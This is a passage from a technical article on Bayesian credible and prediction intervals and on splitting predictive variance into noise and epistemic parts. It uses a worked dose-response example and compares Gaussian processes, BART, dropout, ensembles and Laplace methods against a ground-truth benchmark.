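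The walk can also get stuck. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and compute R-hat, which compares the spread of the pooled draws with the spread within each chain. A value near 1 suggests that the chains agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that the traditional R-hat can miss failures that make an interval inaccurate. They simulated sets of four chains in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others and so barely explored the tails. The traditional R-hat missed the problem because the chains had the same center. Their version, which also compares the chains' distances from the median, detected it. They recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. They also recommend a separate "tail" effective sample size, which is the lower of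 the values for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

An effective sample size of 400 is a minimum for trusting the diagnostics, but the interval's limits can still be imprecise. Vehtari and colleagues measure this error for the lower limit of a 95% interval by finding the 5% and 95% points of a Beta(0.025S + 1, 0.975S + 1) distribution, where S is the effective sample size, and looking up the draws at those two ranks. With S = 400, the ranks are about 1.5% and 4.2%. For the average response at dose 20, the lower limit could therefore fall from 5.6 to 7.0 points below the center, when the exact distance is 6.38. With S = 10,000, the range is 6.2 to 6.5.

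Highest-density limits need more draws than equal-tailed ones. Many windows containing the required share of draws have almost the same width, so chance affects which one is narrowest, and the selected window tends to be too short. Liu and colleagues found this bias in simulations with 500 draws. They propose averaging neighboring draws around each limit, but note that doubling the number of draws may be simpler when draws take little compute. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) recommends an effective sample size of at least 10,000 for highest-density limits and accepts fewer for equal-tailed ones.

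### Choosing the level

The 95% level is a convention, and some researchers use 89% instead. *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* (2026), a study of how people adapt their movements, uses the 89% interval and calls it "narrower and more interpretable". For a bell-shaped posterior, the 89% interval is 18% narrower than the 95% interval, but only because it contains less of the probability, not because there is less uncertainty. The documentation for *hdi*, a function in the R package bayestestR, lists two advantages of 95%, which are its familiar relationship to the standard deviation and more conservative analyses.

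In a safety problem, the interval's level should depend on how often users can tolerate an outcome beyond the limit. Often only one direction is dangerous. Suppose a very high response at dose 20 is toxic and a low one is harmless. The two-sided 95% prediction interval ends at 71.0 points, and 2.5% of responses should exceed that. A one-sided 95% bound is lower, at 69.8 points, because the full 5% lies above it. If the clinic can accept only one such response in 1,000, the bound has to be 75.3 points.

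The upper end of a highest-density interval is a poor substitute for a one-sided bound, because the probability above it depends on the shape of the posterior. For the noise variance, 4.8% of the posterior lies above the upper limit of 11.8 and only 0.2% lies below the lower limit. A reader who assumed 2.5% on each side would underestimate the chance of a variance above 11.8 by almost half. Equal-tailed intervals are the safer default when people will act on one of the limits, even though they work badly when the posterior peaks at zero.

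### How the prior affects the interval

With few data, the prior can affect the limits far more than the choice of rule does. We can do the calculation by hand for the study with no side effects in ten patients. If the prior for the risk is a Beta(a, b) distribution, and x of n patients have the side effect, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so the prior in effect adds imaginary patients to the real ones. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate because the posterior belongs to the same family.

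| Prior for the risk | Posterior | Mean risk | Equal-tailed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 11) | 8.3% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(½, 10½) | 4.5% | 0.005% to 21.7% |
| Moderate, Beta(2, 18) | Beta(2, 28) | 6.7% | 0.8% to 17.8% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 99) | Beta(1, 109) | 0.9% | 0.02% to 3.3% |

The first two priors are standard choices for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge, yet the upper limits of their intervals differ by almost 7 percentage points. The moderate prior, centered on a risk of 10%, makes the interval 40% narrower than the uniform prior. The narrower interval is an improvement if the earlier evidence is sound and comes from similar patients. The optimistic prior is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 98 earlier patients without a side effect, and it almost entirely determines the result.

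The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. If 50 of 1,000 patients had the side effect, the interval would be 3.8% to 6.5% under both the uniform and the moderate prior. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their bands, which differed most between priors when there were 20 observations. A narrower interval does not guarantee coverage.

Kruschke advises analysts to show that other vague priors give similar results if their own prior is vague, and to show the result under a vague prior if their own is informed. In the ten-patient study, different vague priors would give different results, and a report on the study should state this.

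### What to report

An interval is interpretable only if the reader knows how the analyst formed it. For the next patient at dose 20, a complete statement would give:

- **Limits and level:** 56.0 to 71.0 points, 95%.
- **Type:** equal-tailed, two-sided.
- **Target:** the response of one new patient at dose 20.
- **Noise:** included, with a standard deviation fixed at 2 points.
- **Prior:** flat for the line's height and slope.

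If the interval's limits came from simulation, the report should also give R-hat and the effective sample size in the tails. For a credible band, it should state whether the credible level applies at each dose or to the whole line.

The entry for noise is needed because terminology varies. Kruschke uses "credible interval" for both parameters and predicted values. In *Are you sure?*, a survey of methods that search for a regression equation, Reuter and de Franca (2026) use "prediction interval" when the interval includes noise.

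Many published Bayesian analyses do not fully report the prior. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles in which 56% did not give the prior's settings and 88% did not test how much the prior affected the results. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* examined 37 articles from a field where the prior often includes data from other studies. Only 57% gave the prior's parameter values, and 30% reported a sensitivity analysis. Without those details, a reader shown a 95% credible interval of 0.02% to 3.3% for the side effect could not tell that it is based on 10 observed patients and a prior equivalent to 98 more.

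## Splitting predictive variance into its sources

In the ten-patient trial, the predictive variance at dose 5.5 was 4 for noise plus 0.4 for uncertainty about the line. At dose 20 it was 4 plus 10.6. Both sums are cases of the law of total variance, which holds for any model whose predictions have a finite variance:

Var(y*|D) = E[Var(y*|θ)] + Var(E[y*|θ])

On the right-hand side, the outer average and variance are over the posterior distribution of θ. Var(y*|θ) measures how widely outcomes would scatter if θ were the true parameter values, and its posterior average is the noise term. E[y*|θ] is the mean outcome given θ, and its posterior variance is the parameter term.

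The proof splits the difference between an outcome and the overall prediction into two parts, the outcome's difference from the line that produced it and that line's difference from the overall prediction. Squaring their sum gives the two squared differences and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the noise around any given line averages to zero.

### Computing both terms from posterior draws

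Each posterior draw implies a mean outcome and a noise variance for the new case. The average of the noise variances is the noise term, and the variance of the means is the parameter term, so there is no need to simulate outcomes. If the noise varies with the input, the analyst works out each draw's noise variance at the new input. Suppose the scatter in the trial widens with the dose, and four draws give these values for a patient at dose 20:

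| Draw | Mean outcome | Noise standard deviation | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 66 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 59 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 68 | 4 | 16 |

The noise term is 16.5 and the parameter term is 13.25, so the predictive variance is 29.75. A real analysis would use thousands of draws. The noise term has to be an average of variances, because averaging the standard deviations and squaring the result gives 16, which is too low. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the same calculation for an ensemble of neural networks in which each network outputs a mean and a variance.

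The noise term can include lack of knowledge too. When the analyst has to estimate the noise variance from the ten patients, the estimate is 4, but the posterior mean is 4 × 8/6 = 5.33 because the posterior has a long upper tail. With 100 patients at each dose and the same estimate, the posterior mean would be 4.01. More data would therefore remove about a quarter of the original noise term.

### Variances add but interval widths do not

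At dose 5.5, noise alone gives a 95% half-width of 3.92 points, and uncertainty about the line gives 1.24. Together they give √(3.92² + 1.24²) = 4.11. Adding the half-widths to get 5.16 would be right only if both errors always reached their extremes together and in the same direction. Because the errors are independent, they often partly cancel, so an interval of ±5.16 would contain about 98.6% of outcomes instead of 95%. At dose 20, 3.92 and 6.38 combine to 7.49, not 10.30. This rule for half-widths assumes that both errors follow bell curves, but the variances of independent errors add whatever their distributions.

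Interval widths are also a poor guide to how much each source of uncertainty matters. At dose 5.5, the credible interval for the mean is 30% as wide as the prediction interval, but parameter uncertainty contributes only 9% of the predictive variance. Removing parameter uncertainty would narrow the prediction interval by 5%.

This confusion affects the debate over whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated at all. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber and colleagues give the usual prediction interval for a linear regression, in which both kinds appear under a square root, and conclude that the total does not split additively even in this simple model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) quote that remark in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* to argue that an additive split fails in theory as well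 as in practice. But the square root appears only because the formula describes a width, and squaring the half-width restores the sum. Gruber and colleagues later split the expected squared error into noise, estimation variance and squared bias, which do add.

In the interval formula for a linear regression with a flat prior, the parameter variance is a multiple of the noise variance, so noisier measurements increase both.

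### Three terms and the order of conditioning

The law can be applied again to split the variance further. For two unknowns, U and V:

Var(y*|D) = E[Var(y*|U,V)] + E[Var(E[y*|U,V] | U)] + Var(E[y*|U])

The terms are the noise, the variance that V contributes once U is known, and the variance that U contributes by itself. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) examines the effect of swapping the roles of U and V. The total stays the same because the model and the data determine it, and the noise term stays the same too, but the other two terms can change.

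Their main example is a bell curve with an unknown mean and an unknown variance. The trial at dose 5.5 has the same structure, with the height of the line as the mean. When the noise is also unknown, the predictive variance is about 5.9, which splits as follows:

| Order | Noise | Added by V once U is known | Contributed by U alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = noise level, V = mean | 5.33 | 0.53 | 0 |
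| U = mean, V = noise level | 5.33 | 0 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the zero means that learning the noise level would not change the best guess, which is 20 points either way. In the second row, it means that once the mean is known, the noise level does not affect the expected outcome. Uncertainty about the noise level still matters, since it raised the noise term from 4 to 5.33. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that a zero term does not by itself justify dropping a variable from the model.

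The zero in the first row also depends on the prior. The term is zero if the prior is flat or its width scales with the noise. If earlier studies instead suggested a height of 14 points, give or take 1, whatever the noise, the best guess would be 19.0 for a noise standard deviation of 1.4 but 16.5 for one of 3.8, because noisier trial data get less weight. The best guess would then vary with the noise level, so the term would be positive.

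In the bell-curve example, both orders attribute the 0.53 to the mean. Another of the paper's examples, about counts, shows that the order can change the attribution too. Suppose ten clinics have filed 50 reports of side effects, and each clinic reports any given side effect with probability one half. The number of side effects at a clinic follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, with an unknown average rate. With a very weak prior, the posterior for that rate has mean 10 and variance 2. The variance of the number of reports from an eleventh clinic is then 5.5:

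- **Conditioning on the rate, then the clinic's count:** 2.5 from chance in reporting, 2.5 from chance in the count, 0.5 from the unknown rate.
- **Conditioning on the clinic's count, then the rate:** 2.5 from chance in reporting, 3.0 from the unknown count, 0 from the rate.

Both answers are correct. Learning the true rate would reduce the variance by 0.5 on average, but it would not reduce it at all if the analyst already knew how many side effects had occurred at the new clinic. A report that attributes a share of the variance to one parameter should therefore state the order in which the quantities are assumed to be learned.

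Despite this ambiguity, the expansions are useful for comparing sources of uncertainty, because all the terms of the predictive variance are in squared units of the outcome. The posterior variances of different parameters have no common scale, as *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* (Dustin and Clarke, 2024) points out.

### Disagreement between models

If the analyst is unsure which model is right, U can be the model and V its parameters. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by the model's posterior probability. The predictive variance then has three parts: the average noise, the average parameter uncertainty within each model, and the variance of the models' mean predictions, which measures disagreement between models.

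Suppose there is a 10% chance that the response in the trial stops rising at dose 10, and a 90% chance that the straight line continues. The two models are identical over the tested range, so data from the ten patients cannot change these probabilities. But at dose 20, the line predicts 63.5 points and the plateau predicts 33.5.

| Models and data | Noise | Parameters | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
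| Line only, 1 patient per dose | 4 | 10.6 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Line and plateau, 1 patient per dose | 4 | 9.7 | 81 | 94.7 |
| Line and plateau, 100 patients per dose | 4 | 0.1 | 81 | 85.1 |

The disagreement term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 30² = 81, so an alternative with a 10% probability makes the predictive variance more than six times as large. Observing a hundred times as many patients at the same doses would not change this term. A single patient at dose 20 would almost settle which alternative is correct.

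The total variance is still a poor basis for an interval here. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean prediction of 60.5 runs from about 41 to 80, and it would miss nearly every patient if the response levels off. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that intervals built from the predictive variance rely on a bell-shaped distribution, and the distribution here has two peaks.

A small disagreement term means the choice among the listed models hardly matters for this prediction. But the term's size depends on which models are on the list, how similar they are and how much prior weight each receives. The calculation leaves out doubt about whether the list is adequate, which *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls "ontological" uncertainty.

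### What counts as noise depends on the inputs

The noise in a regression is whatever the recorded inputs fail to explain. Gruber and colleagues show this by applying the law of total variance to an unrecorded variable z:

Var(y|x) = E[Var(y|x,z)] + E[(E[y|x,z] − E[y|x])²]

The last term is the variance that z would explain if someone measured it. Suppose half the patients in the trial carry a gene variant. At any given dose, carriers average 1.5 points below the overall mean response and everyone else averages 1.5 points above it. The variant accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of the noise variance of 4. Testing for it moves that 2.25 into the explained part and leaves a noise variance of 1.75, although nothing about the patients has changed.

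Estimating a coefficient for the extra input by itself adds parameter uncertainty. If the variant is spread evenly across the ten doses, parameter uncertainty at dose 5.5 contributes 1.75 × 2/10 = 0.35. The predictive variance falls from 4.4 to 2.1, and the half-width for a new patient from 4.11 to 2.84. The share of variance due to parameters rises from 9% to 17%, so a better model can have a higher epistemic share. An irrelevant input would raise the predictive variance from 4.4 to 4.8.

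*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise describes measuring additional features as a way to reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. For regression, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) scores a policy for choosing what to measure by how much the policy reduces predictive variance.

Some noise may have no hidden cause, such as quantum randomness, which is part of the physical theory itself. A die roll, as Haußmann and colleagues explain, is random only for a model that ignores the die's exact motion. Most noise in medicine, transport and finance is probably more like the die roll, but measuring its causes may be impractical.

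An unrecorded variable can also affect the scatter of the response without affecting its mean. Suppose the variant does not change the mean response, but the noise variance is 7 in carriers and 1 in everyone else. The average noise variance is still 4, and a noise-only interval of ±3.92 covers almost every non-carrier but only 86% of carriers. Gruber and colleagues observe that typical training methods would not select such a variable, because it does not improve the predicted mean. A safety team that checked only average error would also miss it.

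### Whether the distinction is meaningful

The law of total variance is a theorem, so the dispute is about what to call its terms. Critics say the usual formulas do not reliably separate reducible (epistemic) from irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, the distinction Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw.

Some of the criticism concerns classification, where researchers usually measure uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Researchers use the entropy of the averaged prediction as the measure of total uncertainty and the average entropy across posterior draws as the measure of noise. They subtract the second from the first to get the mutual information, which they use as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

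Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some combinations of these measures are impossible with a finite number N of draws. The restriction applies where the noise measure is at most log(2)/N, and it means that the noise measure must exceed the epistemic one for the most confident predictions. For example, if one of two networks is certain of a class and the other gives it 90%, the noise measure is 0.163 and the epistemic measure is 0.036.

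This limit does not apply to the variance split for a continuous outcome. Two draws can each imply zero noise and still have means that differ by any amount. With few draws, the estimate of the parameter term is unreliable, but the parameter and noise terms can still take any combination of values. Yes-or-no outcomes differ because a single probability determines both the mean and the noise.

Another objection to entropy is that its measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give the example of a probability spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. Shifting the range to 0.3–0.7 keeps its width the same but lowers the mutual information from 0.030 to 0.027. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, show that variance-based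 measures do not have this problem. Entropy is also awkward for continuous outcomes because it can be negative. A noise standard deviation of 2 points gives an entropy of 2.11, but recording the same responses in tens of points gives −0.19.

Other objections do apply to regression. Kirchhof and colleagues describe two camps that disagree about the error caused by too simple a model. One counts it as aleatoric because more data will not remove it, and the other counts it as epistemic because a better model would. The variance split puts much of this error in the noise term without flagging it. If the true average responses in the trial lay 1 point above or below the best straight line, the estimated noise variance in a very large study would be about 5 instead of 4.

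Alamri and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated classification problem where they knew the true probabilities. Neural networks with only one or two units per hidden layer were more uncertain than they should have been, even with 20,000 training examples. An observer could easily have mistaken the excess uncertainty for noise, but it disappeared as the networks grew wider.

The word "reducible" is also misleading. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the uncertainty is not noise and no amount of the usual data reduces it, but one observation of a different kind removes it. The proof uses mutual information, but the plateau example has the same structure in terms of variance. More patients at doses 1 to 10 would never reduce the disagreement of 81.

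Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a model that has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means how much the remaining candidates disagree, and close to its minimum if it means how many remain. The variance split uses the first meaning, which is more useful for someone deciding whether to give a patient dose 20. Even with only two candidates left, the dose could still harm the patient if one of them predicts a toxic response.

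Kirchhof and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots, which can ask users for missing information, and they accept that the two measures have been useful in more structured tasks. They also cite near-perfect correlations between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, but those correlations come from image classifiers and reflect how particular estimators behave.

The most direct defense of the distinction is *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026), by Sale and colleagues. According to Alamri and colleagues, the paper argues that the distinction is always relative to a stated setup, which determines whether the analyst may add data, inputs or more flexible models. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another, and the paper attributes the alleged failures to particular formulas. This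 answers most of the objections, but only for papers that state their setup. Alamri and colleagues would ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty rather than whether it is reducible.

They also explain why there are so many competing measures. They start from a loss function, which is a rule for scoring predictions. Squared error leads to the variance split and logarithmic loss leads to the entropy split, and both are versions of the law of total variance. They include in the same scheme the regression measures assessed by Bülte and colleagues (2026), who set out axioms that such measures should satisfy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) likewise derive a family of measures in which the choice of loss determines the measure.

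Whether most of the uncertainty is epistemic can depend on how it is measured. Fishkov, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, derive measures for regression from the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution with the outcome. For a bell curve, the measure of spread based on this score is proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. At dose 20, subtracting the noise part from the total under this measure attributes 48% of the uncertainty to the parameters, while the variance split attributes 73%, and both figures are correct for their own measure.

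Alamri and colleagues add a term, grounding, that the usual split leaves out. Under squared error, it is the squared distance between the averaged prediction and the true mean. Suppose the analyst considers only the straight line, but the response actually levels off at 33.5 points. At dose 20, the predictive variance is 14.6, while the grounding term is 30² = 900.

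## Estimating the split with tree models and neural networks

A straight line is too rigid for most real problems. Flexible models let the data determine the shape of the relationship, but few have an exact formula for the posterior, so software has to approximate it. The split still comes from the means and noise variances of a set of plausible models, as with posterior draws, but methods differ in how they obtain these models.

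### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a prior on the whole curve instead of on a line's height and slope. Under this prior, the curve's heights at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the heights at two inputs are correlated, and the correlation usually fades as the inputs move apart. If the kernel and the noise are known, the posterior is exact, and the epistemic variance at an input x is

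k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + N)⁻¹kₓ

where k(x, x) is the prior variance at x, K holds the prior covariances between the training inputs, kₓ holds those between x and the training inputs, and N is a diagonal matrix of noise variances.

Suppose the analyst of the ten-patient trial keeps the fitted line as a fixed baseline and models departures from it with a Gaussian process. The departures have a prior standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of exp(−d²/18) between doses d units apart. At dose 5.5 the epistemic variance is 1.4, compared with 0.4 for the straight line, because the curve can now bend between patients. At dose 20 the variance is 100, compared with 10.6 for the straight line. It is almost equal to the prior variance because no patient took a dose close enough to 20 to reduce it. The 95% prediction interval there is 63.5 ± 20, which still excludes the plateau at 33.5 from the earlier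 example. Far from the data, the width of the interval depends on the prior the analyst chose.

Analysts usually estimate the kernel's settings from the data and treat them as fixed, and the standard Gaussian process model assumes the same noise everywhere. A variational version adds a second Gaussian process for the log of the noise variance. It approximates the posteriors of both processes with Gaussians over their values at a few hundred representative inputs, which also avoids inverting a matrix with a row for every case. Researchers have also stacked Gaussian processes in layers, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes*, call the usual Gaussian approximation a strong restriction when the true posterior has several peaks.

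### Bayesian additive regression trees

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) predict the mean by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dose is below 6, and assigns a number to each final group. *BART* (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2008) uses 200 trees by default. Its prior gives 83% probability to trees with only two or three final groups and shrinks the numbers so that no single tree dominates.

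A Markov chain revises the trees one at a time, fitting each to what the others leave unexplained, and then draws a new noise variance. Each round yields one complete curve and one noise variance, the two quantities needed to compute the split. The trees change shape from round to round, so the epistemic term covers uncertainty about the form of the relationship as well as its parameters, as *Bayesian additive regression trees and the General BART model* (2019) points out.

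The quality of the draws depends on how well the chain explores the possible trees, and standard BART assumes bell-shaped noise with a constant variance. Kapelner and Bleich (2013), in *bartMachine*, fitted BART to the log prices of 160 cars. They tested the residuals, found weak evidence against the bell shape (p = 0.046), and advise caution with the intervals in such cases. The estimated noise variance was 0.008, but the mean squared error on held-out cars was 0.030, so intervals based on noise alone would have been only about half as wide as they needed to be.

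BART extrapolates very differently from a Gaussian process. The trees split only at doses that occur in the data, so every tree puts a patient at dose 20 in the same group as the patient at dose 10, the highest dose in the data. Both patients get the same prediction and the same interval, and the interval does not widen however far the dose rises above 10.

### Networks with a noise output, and dropout

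A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and the weights, often millions of them, are its parameters. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, showed how to get both parts of the split from one network. The network has two outputs for each input, a mean ŷ and a log noise variance s, and training minimizes the average of

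½ exp(−s)(y − ŷ)² + ½s

Raising s reduces the penalty for a large error but adds ½s to the loss. The best value of s is the log of the expected squared error at that input, so the network can learn where outcomes are noisy without noise labels. On its own, such a network is a plug-in model with no epistemic term.

To estimate the epistemic term, Kendall and Gal used dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. They left it on during prediction and ran each image through the network 50 times. Each pass uses a different selection of units and is treated as one draw from the posterior. In effect, this crudely approximates the posterior with mixtures of two narrow bell curves, one of them centered at zero.

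They tested the method on estimating the distance to each point in a photograph. They trained on images from the Make3D collection and tested on images from either Make3D or NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes.

| Share of Make3D used in training | Test images | Noise variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Make3D | 0.51 | 7.73 |
| Half | Make3D | 0.52 | 4.38 |
| All | Make3D | 0.49 | 2.78 |
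| Quarter | NYUv2 | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| All | NYUv2 | 0.46 | 4.87 |

As theory predicts, more training data reduced the epistemic variance and left the noise variance roughly level. On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, the epistemic variance rose but the noise variance did not, so a system that tracked only noise would not have detected the change. But the network trained on all the data had a lower epistemic variance on unfamiliar images (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar ones (7.73), so a threshold that detects unfamiliar images for one model may fail for another.

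The noise output takes almost no computation, but 50 dropout passes often made prediction about 50 times slower. At 150 milliseconds per pass, each image takes 7.5 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

### Ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) question whether dropout approximates a posterior, since analysts often set the dropout rate without using the data. They train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the networks take the place of posterior draws.

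They present the method as an alternative to Bayesian modeling. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) describes an ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior, because each network converges to a different local optimum of the training loss.

In the ten-patient trial, an ensemble of straight lines would miss the epistemic uncertainty entirely. Least squares for a straight line has a single optimum, so five lines fitted from different starting points would be identical, and the ensemble's epistemic variance would be zero at every dose. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest resampling the data for each member when a model has only one optimum. For neural networks, they found that resampling made performance worse, and they note that each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

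A small ensemble also gives an imprecise estimate of the variance between its members' predictions. If the predictions of five members were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of their sample variance would be about 70% of the true variance.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation adds the epistemic term to a single network after training. It approximates the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centered on their fitted values, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the posterior's peak. The sharper the peak, the smaller the uncertainty. For a straight line with known noise, the log posterior is quadratic, so the method exactly reproduces the earlier formula σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For a network, it ignores any skew in the posterior and any other peaks.

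H has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. A common shortcut is to apply the approximation only to the last layer and treat all earlier layers as fixed, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) does. The last layer is a linear regression on features that the earlier layers compute, so the calculation is the same as for the trial, with those features in place of the dose. The noise still comes from the network's variance output. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found the Laplace approximation on par with other approximations, typically with much less computation.

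A serious weakness of the shortcut is that an unusual patient gets the same epistemic variance as a typical one if the earlier layers map both to the same features.

### Testing the estimates against a known answer

Real data cannot be used to determine which method estimates epistemic uncertainty best, because the correct value is unobservable. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built problems where the correct value is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and bike rentals, and replaced the outcomes with simulated ones. For each task, they drew a random function from a known prior, added noise of known variance, and trained every method on the result. They then updated the same prior with the same training data to get a reference posterior with the correct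 prior and noise model.

The priors were Gaussian processes, sums of trees and small neural networks. The tasks also used four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training cases, one of which left out the most outlying fifth of the data. There were 312 tasks in total, each run with 10 random seeds. In a check of the reference posterior, its 90% intervals contained the true curve 90% of the time.

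Under squared error, the expected loss of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + posterior spread + deployment gap

The posterior spread is the variance of the curve's height under the reference posterior. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the reference posterior's mean. Wizgall and colleagues count both as epistemic uncertainty.

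Suppose the reference posterior is the earlier mixture, with a 90% chance of the line and a 10% chance of the plateau. At dose 20, its mean is 60.5 points and its variance is 90.7, of which 9.7 comes from uncertainty within each model and 81 from the difference between them. An analyst who uses only the line predicts 63.5, so the deployment gap is 3² = 9. Adding this to the variance gives an epistemic uncertainty of 99.7, compared with 10.6 under the line's own posterior.

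The spread of a model's draws cannot reveal the model's bias because it misses any error that all of the draws share, as Jiménez and colleagues argue. For example, adding 30 points to every draw would leave the spread unchanged. The reference posterior reveals the bias but is available only in simulations.

The grounding term of Alamri and colleagues also measures bias, but against a single true curve. If the line happens to be right and its fit is exact, that term is zero at dose 20, even though data from patients at doses 1 to 10 could not have shown that the line holds there. The benchmark's definition still includes the uncertainty from the missing data.

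Wizgall and colleagues scored 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the test cases in the correct order from least to most uncertain. The correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. The variational Gaussian process with a second process for the noise and the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process did best on both. The latter is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process and whose earlier layers have capped weights, so that dissimilar inputs keep dissimilar features.

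Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the reference posterior's spread more closely than it tracked the spread and the deployment gap combined. We would expect this if the estimates leave out the methods' bias.

The rankings were fairly stable across priors, though methods did better when the true curve came from a prior like their own. The tree methods gained about four places when the true curve was a sum of trees, while the Gaussian processes and neural networks gained less than one place from a matching prior.

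Capping the weights also helped other methods that depend on one network's features. It raised the last-layer Laplace approximation's correlation with epistemic uncertainty by 0.10, while heavier conventional regularization raised it by only about half as much. Capping did not help ensembles or dropout, which rely on disagreement between models or forward passes.

### When the two estimates move together

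Kirchhof and colleagues cite near-perfect correlations between the two estimates in image classifiers as evidence against the split. But even accurate estimates should be somewhat correlated, because noisier measurements increase both kinds of uncertainty. In the benchmark, the true noise variance and the true posterior spread had an average rank correlation of 0.42.

Most methods were close to that figure. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for deep ensembles, 0.40 for the last-layer Laplace approximation, 0.50 for dropout and 0.51 for the variational Gaussian process. If epistemic uncertainty also includes the deployment gap, the true correlation falls to between 0.14 and 0.31, depending on the method, and every method's estimates are too strongly correlated. The size of the problem therefore depends on the definition, but under either one it is milder for most regression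 methods than the image results suggest.

Evidential methods are the exception, because they train a single model to output the parameters of a distribution over the mean and the noise variance, without draws. In the boosted-tree version, the estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues trace part of the problem to a parameter ν that divides the total variance between noise and epistemic uncertainty in the ratio ν to 1. Different values of ν can give the same predictive distribution, so the likelihood cannot determine the split. At dose 20, for example, an evidential model could divide the total variance of 14.6 into 4 for noise and 10.6 for epistemic uncertainty, or the other way round, and fit the outcomes equally well.

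A low correlation between the estimates does not show that either one is accurate. The methods with the least excess correlation did not come closest to the truth.

### The red-wine test

Researchers often judge epistemic estimates by whether they rise on unfamiliar data. Wizgall and colleagues checked this practice by training the methods on white wines and testing them on red ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen red wine has a higher epistemic estimate than a randomly chosen white wine, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

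Most red wines lie far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, so measuring that distance is enough to detect them. The researchers therefore repeated the test on red and white wines at matching distances from the training data.

| Basis of the score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.53 |
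| Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Dropout | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.93 | 0.42 |

On all wines, the ranking of methods was close to that in the main benchmark. After matching, the agreement largely disappeared and the ensembles ranked highest. The matched red wines really did have higher uncertainty than the white ones, because they had unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity. In the tasks where the researchers could calculate it exactly, the true posterior spread was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones. The ratio was 1.49 in the ensemble's estimates but only 1.05 in the variational Gaussian process's. Yet the variational Gaussian process tracked differences among the white wines much more accurately than the ensemble did.

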